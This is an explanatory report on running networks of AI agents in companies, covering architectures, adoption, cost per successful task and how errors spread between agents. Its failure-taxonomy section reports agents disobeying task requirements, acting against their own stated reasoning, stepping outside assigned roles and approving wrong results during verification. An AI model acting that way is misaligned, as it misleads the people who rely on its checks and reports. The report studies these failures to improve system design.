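# Running networks of AI agents in companies: safety, complexity and business value

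## What is a multi-agent AI system, and how do companies use them today?

A multi-agent AI system consists of two or more AI agents that can affect what the others do or know. An agent is a language model that plans a step, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats until it finishes the task. Companies use agents to write code, process invoices, answer customers and book travel. Some companies run several together, so that one agent's output becomes another's starting point. Software firms have gone furthest, with hundreds of agents working on one codebase. Elsewhere in business, companies still rarely connected agents deliberately in mid-2026, although agents can affect each other unintentionally when they use the same documents and calendars.

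### How one agent works

The language model at the centre of an agent only reads and produces text or similar data. Ordinary software does the rest. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, divides this software into a harness and a scaffold. The harness repeatedly turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back to the model. The scaffold gives the model resources such as web search, company databases, files and a memory.

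Suppose a finance department asks an agent why a supplier's invoice is still unpaid. The harness gives the model the question and a list of the tools it may use. The model writes a short plan and then a request to search the ledger for the invoice number. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the text the model reads next. If the ledger shows no purchase order, the model may request a search of the ordering system, then of the supplier's emails. The loop ends when the model writes an answer instead of another request. The harness can also end the loop after a set number of rounds, or hold an action such as a payment until a person approves it.

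Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study from Google and MIT, write this loop as three equations. In simplified notation:

a(t) = π(h(t))  
o(t) = E(a(t))  
h(t+1) = h(t) followed by a(t) and o(t)

Here h(t) is the agent's history at step t, which begins with the task description. The decision rule π, in practice the language model, uses that history to choose an action a(t). The environment E returns an observation o(t), and the harness appends the action and the observation to the history. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, so on a long task the harness eventually has to cut part of the history. Tokens are the units of text a model reads and writes, and vendors usually charge by the token.

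Plenty of business software calls a language model without any such loop. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes workflows from agents by who decides the steps. In a workflow, a programmer sets the sequence in advance and the model fills in some of the steps, while in an agent the model directs its own steps. A program that has a model label each incoming email and then files it under that label is a workflow, however good the model. An agent told to clear the inbox chooses whether to open an attachment, look up the customer or draft a reply. Workflows are more predictable on well-defined tasks, while agents suit problems where nobody can predict the number of steps, but agents cost more and leave more room for errors to compound. Anthropic therefore advises developers to start with the simplest solution that works, often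 a single call to a model, and to add complexity only when it demonstrably improves the outcome.

People in the field use "workflow", "agent" and "agentic AI" inconsistently. Anthropic classes a system as a workflow if a central model invents subtasks as it goes and delegates them to other models. Under Reid and colleagues' definition, those same models would be agents if each ran its own loop. The OECD's *Putting agentic AI systems to work*, which draws on interviews in 25 organisations, uses "agentic AI" for systems of several co-ordinated agents. A buyer who sees "agentic AI" in a vendor's brochure still has to find out how many loops the product runs and what each one can access or change.

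### From one agent to several

Two agents form a system when they are linked. Reid and colleagues define a link as any channel through which one agent affects another, such as a plain-language message, a formatted request from one program to another, or a file that both can edit. Two running copies of the same agent count as two agents because each has its own history. Kim and colleagues point out that an agent that rereads and corrects its own draft is still a single agent, because all the reasoning happens in one loop.

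The most familiar link between agents is the handoff, in which one agent passes work or information to another. Reid and colleagues imagine a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney for a conference the following week and two nights in a hotel near the venue. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent as a plain sentence that doesn't give the departure city or the class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually right, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. With a structured handoff, which uses a fixed format with named fields, the booking agent would see that the fields for departure airport and cabin class were empty and ask the chatbot to get the details from the contractor before buying anything.

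Agents can stand in several arrangements to one another, and Kim and colleagues compared four.

*Independent agents* work without exchanging messages, and a program combines their outputs at the end. For example, five agents might each summarise one region's sales reports while a script pastes the summaries into one file. This is fast because all five run at once, but if two summaries contradict each other, no agent can detect it.

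*A central orchestrator* is an agent or program that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and collects the results. When a company answers a tender, the orchestrator could give pricing to one agent, legal terms to another and the technical description to a third, then send back any part that doesn't fit the rest. The other agents communicate only with the orchestrator, so the company can check all the work in one place, but tasks can also queue there.

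*Peer-to-peer* agents have no coordinator above them. Agents for sales, legal and finance might circulate a draft contract, each responding to the others' changes, until they agree or reach a limit on the number of rounds.

*A mixed arrangement* keeps the orchestrator but also lets some workers communicate directly. If the agents were planning a product launch, for example, the scheduling agent could send a changed date directly to the budget agent.

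The arrangements differ considerably in how much communication they create. In the table, n is the number of agents, k the maximum number of steps per agent, r the number of rounds in which the orchestrator assigns work, and d the number of discussion rounds. The last column gives the communication overhead that Kim and colleagues measured relative to a single agent, using models from 2025 and earlier.

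| Arrangement | Who can message whom | Model calls grow roughly with | Measured overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each agent to a final collector | n × k | 58% |
| Central orchestrator | Orchestrator and each worker | r × n × k | 285% |
| Peer-to-peer | Every agent and every other agent | d × n × k | 263% |
| Mixed | Orchestrator and workers, plus some workers directly | r × n × k, plus peer messages | 515% |

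Central control seems to be more common than decentralised control in multi-agent designs. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) classified 70 agent-system projects. Thirty per cent supported only a single agent, 18.6% had a central coordinator with workers, 12.9% allowed agents to start further agents at several levels, and 5.7% used decentralised swarms. These figures describe what the software supports, which may differ from what its users switch on. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) is closer to practice. It analysed 138 conference talks that practitioners gave between September 2024 and September 2025. Many speakers described a supervising agent that interprets the goal, allocates tasks and checks the results, although team-like and swarm designs also appeared. Speakers also described starting with a minimal set of agents and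 adding more only when they could measure a gain. Conference speakers are not a random sample of companies, so the talks are better evidence of what experienced teams do than of what is typical.

### Links that nobody designed

A company can end up with a multi-agent system without choosing any of the four arrangements. Reid and colleagues note that productivity agents acting for different employees may encounter each other through shared documents, calendars or codebases. For example, two managers might have assistant agents that can both edit a team calendar. One agent moves a meeting to clear an afternoon, and the other books a client into it. When the first agent next checks the calendar, it finds a conflict and starts rescheduling again. The agents are now responding to each other's actions without having exchanged any messages.

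The same thing happens in code, even inside deliberately designed teams. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes how two planning agents at Cursor, a company that sells AI coding tools, would unknowingly build the same concept in different ways within one codebase.

Links between agents can also come from outside the company. A company may build a customer-service agent on the assumption that it will talk to people, but a customer may send an agent of their own. Reid and colleagues warn that the system then includes an agent the company doesn't control. This matters because they sort deployments by whether one organisation, a set of shared rules or no common authority governs the agents. A company that lists only the agents it has bought or built will miss these links. It also needs to list the places those agents can write to and the outsiders who can reach them.

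### What companies were running in mid-2026

Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial services firms and startups that supply agents. They describe their findings as a snapshot of a fast-moving market. They thank only ten people by name for advice on industry practice, so their report can show patterns but not how common those patterns are.

Inside companies, agents were found mostly in jobs where a person can review the output or software can test it. Coding assistants were the clearest example. Other agents did multi-step research for staff, or organised schedules and bookings. Employees didn't need technical skill to get an agent, because suppliers were building them into everyday office software.

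Agents that dealt with customers had much less freedom. Firms used them for high-volume work, such as extracting information from submitted documents, or answering questions from a handbook and refusing when they found no relevant source. Some of these products used several agents in sequence, with a router that read the query and passed it to a specialist. Often only one agent was active at a time, and the specialist received the whole original conversation, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. Most of the agent startups Reid and colleagues knew of were selling tightly limited agents, even though they expected startups to be the most likely to try highly autonomous ones.

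Deliberate coordination was rare. The organisations each had several agents but were not building systems that explicitly connected them, and the same report found no company intentionally linking agents across business functions through explicit protocols. Products for doing so already existed. The report lists ServiceNow's orchestrator, which coordinates specialised agents across departments, and a trial at the telecoms company Telstra in which agents detect an outage and move network applications to working hardware. Coding was the exception in everyday use, with commercial tools already starting worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel.

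Surveys from the same months show that agents are spreading, mainly in big companies. In McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue said their organisations were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. About two in ten of all respondents said their organisations were scaling coding agents. These figures include all agents, whether or not they are connected to each other.

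Using more agents has not always helped companies. The Fortune article *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026) reports that the software company Salesforce cut its internal agents from hundreds to a few that it believed would bring specific benefits. The technology services firm Kyndryl spent its first year counting agents, then decided it learned little from the count and focused on its business processes instead. The mining company Freeport-McMoRan chose tasks for its agents from the start based on their volume and the manual effort they required. In six months, its agents processed about $500 million of invoices for one product line, where prices depend on the by-products in each load. The company reported significant savings.

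### Larger teams in software

Software firms were moving the other way. By July 2026 Cursor had a system in which planner agents split a goal into tasks and worker agents carry them out, with hundreds running at once. Lin puts its peak at around 1,000 commits (saved changes to the code) per second, compared with about 1,000 per hour for the version Cursor ran earlier that year. Existing version control systems, which record and merge changes, could not keep up, so Cursor had to write a new one. It has used these teams of agents to find and fix vulnerabilities in open-source software, extend the automated tests on its own code, produce training data and solve mathematical problems.

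Cursor has a product to sell, but users have made similar reports. Kalzumeus Software's *Multiagent coding is the future* (2026), an essay by Patrick McKenzie, describes an internal tool at the hedge fund Situational Awareness that runs between two and more than a hundred Claude agents on one development machine. The arrangement is mixed, since the agents can message one another and the user can also ask a manager process for ten more, which start work within seconds. Standing instructions are in plain English, such as a request that agents making small fixes combine them every few hours. McKenzie consults for the fund, which has a large stake in Anthropic, and this may have influenced his enthusiasm. He reports that the AI labs had not yet made good products of this kind. At the payments company Stripe, which he advises, autonomous agents write and merge thousands of pull requests, or proposed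 code changes, each week.

Toolmakers are also experimenting with looser control. At a November event recorded in *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026), the developer Clement Pang described Intent, an open-source system for running many agents. The agents coordinate mainly through a written specification, which is kept outside any one agent's history so that all of them can read and edit it. Pang said the agents organise themselves around this shared space and also use it for logs, research and designs.

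These examples show that the mid-2026 picture of a coding tool with a few helpers is already out of date for the leading software firms. They don't show how many companies run teams of agents like these, and they come from people who build or favour them. Coding may have moved first because software can test code automatically and errors surface quickly, as Reid and colleagues observe, whereas in law a qualified person has to judge the result.

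The links between agents make a multi-agent system hard to manage. A link makes a second agent worth more than a separate tool, because one agent can build on or check another's work. But the same link can also carry a wrong figure, an unstated assumption or an unauthorised instruction. Links can also multiply faster than agents. If every agent can message every other, five agents have 10 possible pairings and a hundred have 4,950. Routing all messages through an orchestrator reduces the links for a hundred workers to a hundred, but then every worker depends on how well the orchestrator does its job. A manager who adds an agent therefore has to decide which other agents it may affect and who will check for problems it causes them.

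## When do several agents do better than one, and what do they cost?

Several agents tend to do better than one when a task divides into parts that they can work on separately, or when it runs so long that a single agent loses track of it. On short tasks, and on tasks where every step depends on the one before, one agent usually does at least as well for much less money. Researchers disagree about how large the gains are, partly because in many comparisons the team uses more computing power than the single agent.

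### The trade

Suppose a bank wants a report on a company that has asked for a loan. One agent would read the accounts, then the official filings, then the news. Three agents can read them at the same time, each with tools and instructions suited to its source, and a fourth can compare the findings and detect that two of them give different revenue figures. The bank gets its report sooner, with the findings checked against each other. The drawback is coordination overhead, which is the extra tokens, time and lost context when agents communicate. For example, if a subsidiary looked odd in the accounts, the agent reading the news won't have this information unless another agent passes it on, and a summary may leave it out.

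*SquidAgent* (2026), which describes a system for running agents in parallel, identifies two kinds of overhead that are easy to miss. Workers spend tokens rediscovering what the orchestrator learned while planning, which a single agent would still have in its history. Later, an agent has to reconcile pieces of work that don't fit together. The system therefore estimates token costs before each stage and runs the stage in parallel only if that should cost less than doing the work in sequence. Adding agents can also make a job take longer. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) reports that this can happen in coding when agents receive closely linked files, because they keep stopping to question each other or to read changed code.

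There is also a mathematical reason to expect one agent to win if resources are equal. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, write Y for the correct answer, C for everything a single agent can read, and M for the messages that agents in a team pass to one another. Since the agents produce M from C, M can't hold more information about the answer than C does:

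I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here, I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. An agent that works from another agent's summary can do no better than an agent that sees all the information and makes full use of it.

Tran and Kiela gave single agents and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens, which models use for intermediate reasoning. The questions required connecting several facts. With 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% correct, and the best team design, in which agents debated, averaged 38.8%. With 10,000, the difference nearly disappeared, at 42.6% and 42.3%. None of the agents used tools, so the study didn't test how teams compare with single agents when they have to collect new information.

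The proof also assumes that a model uses long texts as effectively as short ones. Tran and Kiela tested that assumption by replacing some of the text with random tokens. With 30% replaced, the single agent was still ahead, but with 70% replaced, a team working in sequence did clearly better.

### When a long task is worth splitting

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, calculate when an agent's history is long enough to justify splitting a task between agents. Each step adds to the history and makes the next step more likely to fail. A fresh agent starts with a short history, but the handoff loses some information. Their example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. They assume plausible, unmeasured values of 1,000 tokens of instructions, 400 more for each transaction, a 300-token summary at each handoff, and about a 2% chance that a handoff ruins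 the job. In this example, a single agent's chance of failing on a transaction rises from about 1% at the start to 5% at the 22nd and 19% at the 100th.

On these numbers, one agent gets all five transactions in a ledger right 94% of the time, while five agents handling one each do so 88% of the time. With 20 transactions, the single agent's success rate drops to 57%, while four agents handling five each reach 71%. The best number of steps per agent is roughly √(2h/a), where h is the loss at a handoff and a is how much each step raises the next step's risk of failure. With h at 0.02 and a at 0.002, that is four or five transactions.

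They then measured both quantities for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, on a real ledger task. From these measurements they predicted that splitting would start to improve results at 10 steps. The split system did better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, with success rates within nine percentage points of the prediction. They ran nothing shorter than 20 steps, so the predicted threshold of 10 steps is still untested.

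In a separate trial with the same model, Anchan and Sen put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text between the instructions and an arithmetic problem. The model's arithmetic barely changed, but the share of responses missing the required answer line rose from zero to 25.5%. This suggests that an agent whose history is too long may still reason well while ignoring a rule it received at the start, so managers should look for missed instructions.

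How a company splits work among agents matters a great deal. Anchan and Sen cite an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which experts divided a task involving long price tables by giving each investor's transactions to separate agents. Compared with sampling several answers from GPT-5 and taking the most common one, this raised the score from 57.0 to 96.5 and cost 16% more. Software that designs teams of agents automatically gained at most 6.6 points on the same task, at roughly two to five times the cost. The experts' design barely helped the older GPT-4o, whose score went from 22.1 to 22.6, presumably because it failed too often even on the short pieces.

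### A controlled comparison across six kinds of work

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with the four team arrangements described earlier: independent, centrally orchestrated, peer-to-peer and mixed. The revised version of their study covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, an arrangement and a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and most teams had three workers.

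Kim and colleagues gave all configurations the same prompts and tools and tried to match the total computing budget, so that each member of a team got a smaller share. The match may not be exact, because their listed settings allow a single agent 10 steps but three workers under an orchestrator up to 45 in total. Any such imbalance would have helped the teams.

The results varied widely by task. The changes in the table are relative to the single agent's success rate, so +80.8% in financial analysis means the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

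| Benchmark and task | One agent's success | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent: financial analysis | 34.9% | Central, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus: research across websites | 31.8% | Peer-to-peer, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| WorkBench: routine office tasks | 62.9% | Peer-to-peer, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench: command-line work | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Central, −19.2% |
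| SWE-bench Verified: fixing software | 52.2% | Mixed, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft: planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | Mixed, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

Using several agents instead of one changed performance by an average of −0.3% across all benchmarks and team arrangements. A company that added agents without considering the task would have paid more for no average improvement.

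The agents' records show why the results for financial analysis and planning differed so much. A single agent with a financial question searched the news, then the filings, then other sources one at a time, but its research was too narrow. Under an orchestrator, one agent researched regulation and news, another the filings and a third the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. In PlanCraft, a single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall. In the team, one agent handled the recipe, another checked an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third did the crafting, although only the third agent's work was necessary.

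Teams also helped less where one agent already did well. Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. In software repair, for example, the weak GPT-5-nano rose from 5% alone to 35% in its best team, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 75% to 70%. Each score is based on 20 tasks and could be off by about 20 points, so the direction of change across many models is stronger evidence than any single comparison.

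Kim and colleagues call these falling returns their most robust finding, but their own checks support it less firmly. The falling-returns term in their equation had a p-value of 0.004 in the main analysis. (A p-value is the probability of a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05.) It rose to 0.105 when they accounted for similarity between results from the same benchmark. The p-value for a different term, the single agent's own score, stayed below 0.05. The 45% mark is therefore better used as a warning than as a cut-off.

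The evidence that teams do worse on tool-heavy work is about as uncertain, since its p-value rose from 0.002 to 0.205 under the same check. Kim and colleagues attribute the effect to teams splitting their tokens, which leaves each agent too few to use many tools properly. But peer-to-peer teams did slightly better than a single agent on WorkBench, which had 16 tools, the most of the six benchmarks.

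### What "17.2 times" means

The study's best-known figures measure error amplification, the growth of errors as agents accept and build on each other's mistakes. Kim and colleagues report amplification of 17.2 times for independent agents, 7.8 for peer-to-peer teams, 5.1 for mixed teams and 4.4 for teams with a central orchestrator.

Independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks, about 1.2 times (not 17 times) the 53.4% rate for single agents. Centrally orchestrated teams failed on 53.7%, practically the same as single agents.

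The larger numbers come from traces, the linked records of what each agent did. Kim and colleagues define amplification at this level as the extra computing work caused by coordination failures between agents. They estimate it from the tokens in the traces, with a single agent set at 1, but give no formula. Their separate count of error types also lists no coordination failures for independent agents, which never communicate, so it is hard to know what the 17.2 measures.

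The ranking is more believable than the ratios, because an orchestrator that reads the workers' results can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer, while a program that only joins the results cannot. The same study also supports this with another measure: independent agents overlooked facts established earlier in the task in 24.1% of cases, compared with 8.3% under an orchestrator.

### How far the results carry over

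Kim and colleagues also built an equation that predicts success from the model, the task and the arrangement. It explains about 37% of the variation in results held back from the fitting (cross-validated R-squared of 0.373). Yet it identified the best of the five arrangements in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 20% for random guessing. This is possible because predictions that are all off by a similar amount on a benchmark can still rank the arrangements correctly.

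However, the held-out cases came from the same six benchmarks, and the equation predicted success rates poorly on kinds of task it had not been fitted to. For web research with three newer models, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3.0, it selected the mixed arrangement each time, which was never the best. Teams of these models still scored higher than single agents, with Gemini 3.0 Pro rising from 36% to 50% and GPT-5.2 from 45% to 48%. Later models have overtaken all of those in the study, so a company can use the idea that divisible work suits teams but needs to measure the benefit for itself.

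Using several agents increased the work per task more consistently than it improved results. A single agent took 7.2 turns per task on average, a centrally orchestrated team 27.7 and a mixed team 44.3. These increases are the 285% and 515% overheads in the earlier table. Central orchestration produced about a third as many successes per token as one agent, presumably because the matched budgets left out much of the communication. Kim and colleagues estimate that turns grow faster than the number of agents, reaching about 157 for a team of ten. They conclude that under a fixed budget, a team of more than three or four agents leaves each agent too little of the budget for reasoning.

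That limit applies to teams that share a fixed budget and talk a lot. Coding firms that run hundreds of agents increase the budget along with the team. Coordination can also be cheap if agents need little from each other. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes an automated research system in which the coordinating agent accounted for only 1.2% to 2.3% of the model bill, because the workers used almost all the tokens on their own searches. This share excludes the cost of the workers reading the coordinator's advice, but it is far below the overheads in Kim and colleagues' teams.

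### Searching for flaws with 45 agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) tests larger teams of more recent models. In one experiment, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and the same instructions, and they could coordinate on a shared forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic had independent agents search assigned sections of the code.

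Using Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 with 6.5 million. However, Anthropic had told the independent agents to look only inside each project's core directories, and roughly half of the 266 flaws lay outside them. Within the core directories, the coordinating agents found about 133 flaws, using roughly 200,000 tokens per flaw, compared with 310,000 for the independent agents. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on this basis.

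So most of the apparent advantage came from a larger budget and the freedom to search anywhere. That freedom may be valuable in itself, since the coordinating agents could go wherever flaws seemed easiest to find, and they built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. But a company could give independent agents the same freedom, and Anthropic doesn't report testing that. The coordinating agents found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, so a security team that can afford both searches has reason to run both.

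The choice of model also made a large difference. With the same arrangement, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws.

### Building a game together

Agents searching for flaws hardly depend on each other, because one agent missing a flaw doesn't stop another from finding it. For a harder test of coordination, Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game for web browsers. Each team had 12 hours, a forum and a shared code repository. Anthropic measured how many of the agents' proposed code changes the team merged into the main version. It also measured code sharing, which is how much of the code in the files an agent worked on came from other agents.

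All the games were bad. They didn't run at a speed people could play at, and their interfaces were baffling. The teams nevertheless worked in very different ways, depending on the generation of the model:

- **Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6** worked in the same files but often produced conflicting changes and then abandoned them. In teams of 80 they opened 876 and 980 proposed changes and completed few. Their merge rate fell steeply as teams grew.
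- **Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview** merged most of their changes, but mainly by avoiding each other. The typical agent wrote nearly everything in its own files.
- **Claude Sonnet 5**, the newest of the five, merged most of its changes while also sharing a good deal of code.

Newer models can therefore coordinate better, but neither metric measures the quality of the product. A manager who saw only the merge rate would have thought several of these projects were going well.

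Anthropic also varied the instructions. It asked some teams only to form groups and work together, gave others a list of groups to form, and gave others a "CEO", an agent whose assignments the rest were told to follow. These variations made little difference. Calling an agent CEO in a prompt gives it much less control than the orchestrators had in Kim and colleagues' study, where all work had to pass through the central agent.

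Smaller coding teams have struggled too. In a study by Diyi Yang and colleagues, leading coding agents lost nearly half their capability when they worked in pairs (Stanford HAI, *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*). The improvement from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 suggests that such results can go out of date within months.

### How many agents are enough?

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents develop eight web applications, including a shop and a library system. They kept the model, roles and task descriptions fixed. Tokens per agent fell as the team grew, reached a minimum at about eight agents (six for a cinema booking system), and then rose.

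Eight may not be the best team size, though, because the study measured tokens per agent, T(n)/n, while a company pays for total tokens, which kept rising as agents were added. If one agent needs 100,000 tokens and eight agents need 40,000 each, tokens per agent have fallen by 60% but the bill has more than tripled. The measure also leaves out the quality of the application and how long it took to build. The study does show that, in this kind of team, tokens per agent also rose beyond about eight agents.

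Wu and colleagues then built a team of agents with specialised roles and a central coordinator, and compared it with Claude Code, which they treat as a single-agent tool. The team completed 85.7% of the required functions and Claude Code completed 82.0%. They used almost the same number of tokens, but the team took 34% longer.

NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* also reports a peak, after which each added agent raised the cost and made the result worse. Its best teams of eight combined two models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. Kim and colleagues found much less benefit from mixing models. Under central control, their mixed teams scored 12.6 points below teams that used only the stronger model, and in peer-to-peer teams they scored only 2 points above. Buying models from several vendors therefore does not reliably produce a better team.

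*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a broader review of 27 papers on agent failures, also concluded that coordination overhead often erases the benefits of collaboration. Only two of the papers were mainly about coordination between agents, so the review adds limited support to the direct experiments.

### Cost per successful task

Success rates and token bills mean little separately. A company needs to know what it pays for each task that ends well. If it checks every result and tries again after a failure, the expected cost is

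cost per success = (model cost per attempt + checking cost per attempt) ÷ success rate

Suppose one agent reads 40,000 new tokens and 400,000 cached ones (text the model has recently processed, which is cheaper) and writes 10,000. *Stateless Language Agents* lists GPT-5.5 prices of $5, $0.50 and $30 per million tokens for these three kinds, so an attempt costs $0.70. We assume that a team of one orchestrator and four workers uses four times as many tokens of each kind, which costs $2.80. A person spends five minutes checking each result, which adds $5 at $60 an hour. The success rates below are rounded averages from Kim and colleagues for one agent and for central orchestration, although their teams had one fewer worker.

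| Task | Success, one agent | Success, five agents | Model cost per success, one and five | With checking, one and five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | $2.00 and $4.44 | $16.29 and $12.38 |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | $1.35 and $5.49 | $10.96 and $15.29 |
| Sequential planning | 57% | 28% | $1.23 and $10.00 | $10.00 and $27.86 |

On model cost alone, one agent is cheaper for all three tasks. In financial analysis, however, the team becomes cheaper overall once checking costs more than about $1.93 per attempt, because the single agent fails more often and a person has to look at every failure.

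This advantage disappears if the team's work is harder to check. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to follow what five agents did, the team's cost per success in financial analysis rises to $20.32, compared with $16.29 for the single agent. The team stays cheaper only if checking its work takes less than about seven and a half minutes (about $7.46).

The formula is optimistic because it assumes that each retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt and that the reviewer catches every mistake. An agent that failed because a task was too hard will probably fail again, and one wrong figure that reaches a customer can cost more than thousands of attempts. However, the formula also leaves out the benefit of speed. A bank that must answer a loan applicant today may reasonably pay more for a team that finishes in an hour.

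### A short test for choosing

1. **Measure one agent first.** Run it on a sample of real tasks, with as large a budget as the team would have, and record the cost per success including checking. Twenty tasks are too few to distinguish 50% from 60%.
2. **If it already succeeds about half the time, try improving it before adding agents.** Better instructions or tools may achieve more than a team and add nothing to coordinate.
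3. **Mark which steps need the results of other steps.** If most of them do, stay with one agent. If several parts could go to people who never speak to each other until the end, a team may help.
4. **Look for signs of an overlong history**, such as instructions the agent follows early on and later ignores. In that case split the task at a natural break, and pass on the full state of the work instead of a summary where possible.
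5. **Try the smallest team that fits the task**, with an agent or program that checks the parts before combining them. Run it on the same tasks, and keep it only if it lowers the cost per success or saves time that is worth the difference.

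## How do mistakes start and spread among cooperating agents?

Agents working towards the same goal can still make mistakes and pass them on. A mistake usually starts small, when one agent misreads an instruction, fills a gap with a guess or stops too early. The next agent tends to accept what it receives and build on it, and the agent that reviews the result may check only whether it looks right. Agents that run on the same model are also likely to make the same mistake, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it appears.

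### What goes wrong in a run

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues collected more than 200 traces, averaging over 15,000 lines each, from seven open-source systems that write software, solve mathematics problems or operate apps. They identified fourteen ways in which teams of agents fail, and many later researchers have used their list.

The annotators started without categories. They read more than 150 traces from five of the systems, named each problem as it came up, and merged similar problems until further traces showed nothing new. Three annotators then labelled the same five traces separately to test whether the definitions were clear. Their agreement was only 0.24 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. After they rewrote the definitions, it rose to 0.92 and then was 0.84 on new traces. OpenAI's o1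 model labelled the traces that people had not. In a test, it found 77% of the failures the human annotators had marked, so the counts below probably miss some.

| Group | What the agents did | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design (41.8%) | Repeated steps they had already completed | 17.1% |
| | Disobeyed the requirements of the task | 11.0% |
| | Didn't recognise when to stop | 9.8% |
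| | Lost part of the conversation history | 3.3% |
| | Stepped outside their assigned role | 0.5% |
| Coordination (36.9%) | Acted differently from their own reasoning | 14.0% |
| | Guessed instead of asking for clarification | 11.7% |
| | Drifted away from the task | 7.2% |
| | Restarted the conversation unexpectedly | 2.3% |
| | Withheld information another agent needed | 1.7% |
| | Ignored another agent's input | 0.2% |
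| Verification (21.3%) | Ended the task too early | 7.8% |
| | Checked the result incompletely or not at all | 6.8% |
| | Checked the result and reached the wrong verdict | 6.7% |

The shares depend on which traces the researchers counted. Another diagram in the same version of the paper gives 37%, 31% and 31% for the three groups, and a revision from October 2025 gives about 44%, 32% and 24%. System design has the largest share each time, but the share for verification varies by ten points.

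The name of the second group is also a little misleading. Its most common failure is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its actions, which can also happen when an agent works alone. Withholding information and ignoring another agent, the two failures that most clearly require a second agent, make up less than 2% of the total. Many failures in teams of agents are therefore single-agent failures that no other agent caught.

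One of the traces shows how two small omissions can block a task. A supervising agent tried to log in to a phone app with an email address as the username. The agent responsible for the app had seen documentation that asked for a phone number, but reported only that the login details were wrong. The supervisor didn't ask what format the app expected, and the two kept failing to log in. Single agents often guess like this too. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a study in which models tended to invent a plausible value when a user's request left out something a tool needed. In a team, the next agent may be unable to tell an invented value from a real one.

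Reviewing agents missed errors because they checked the wrong things. ChatDev, which simulates a software company with agents as programmers and testers, produced a chess program that passed every review but accepted illegal moves. The reviewing agents checked whether the code compiled and had comments, but not whether it followed the rules of chess.

### Which repairs helped

Cemri and colleagues tried two repairs on ChatDev, keeping the same model (GPT-4o) and user requests. The original system got 8 of 32 small programs right. It got 11 right with clearer descriptions of each agent's role, and 13 with an extra review that compared the program with the user's overall goal.

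They take this as evidence that many failures come from how people organise the agents, since the model didn't change. That is a fair reading, but a gain of five programs out of 32 is small and may be partly due to chance, and even the better version failed on most tasks. Clearer requests from the user may not help much either. When Cemri and colleagues asked ChatDev for a Wordle game with a new word every day, it built one with a short fixed list of words. They then told it explicitly not to use a fixed list, and it still used one.

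### Do newer models fail in the same way?

The systems in this study ran on GPT-4o and Claude models of the same period, which are now several generations old, and failed 41% to 87% of their benchmark tasks. Cemri and colleagues predicted that better models alone would not remove the failures, because even organisations of capable people fail when they are badly structured.

Later studies support these findings on verification. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same fourteen categories to diagnostic agents running on three newer models. With Gemini-3-Flash, 66% of failed runs contained an incorrect verification, compared with 14% of successful ones. The figures were 83% and 43% for Kimi-K2, and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. Part of the gap comes from the definition, because an agent that submits a wrong answer has usually approved it first. The figures for successful runs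 may be more useful to a manager. With two of the three models, around half of these runs included an incorrect verification, so a good result is weak evidence that the checking works.

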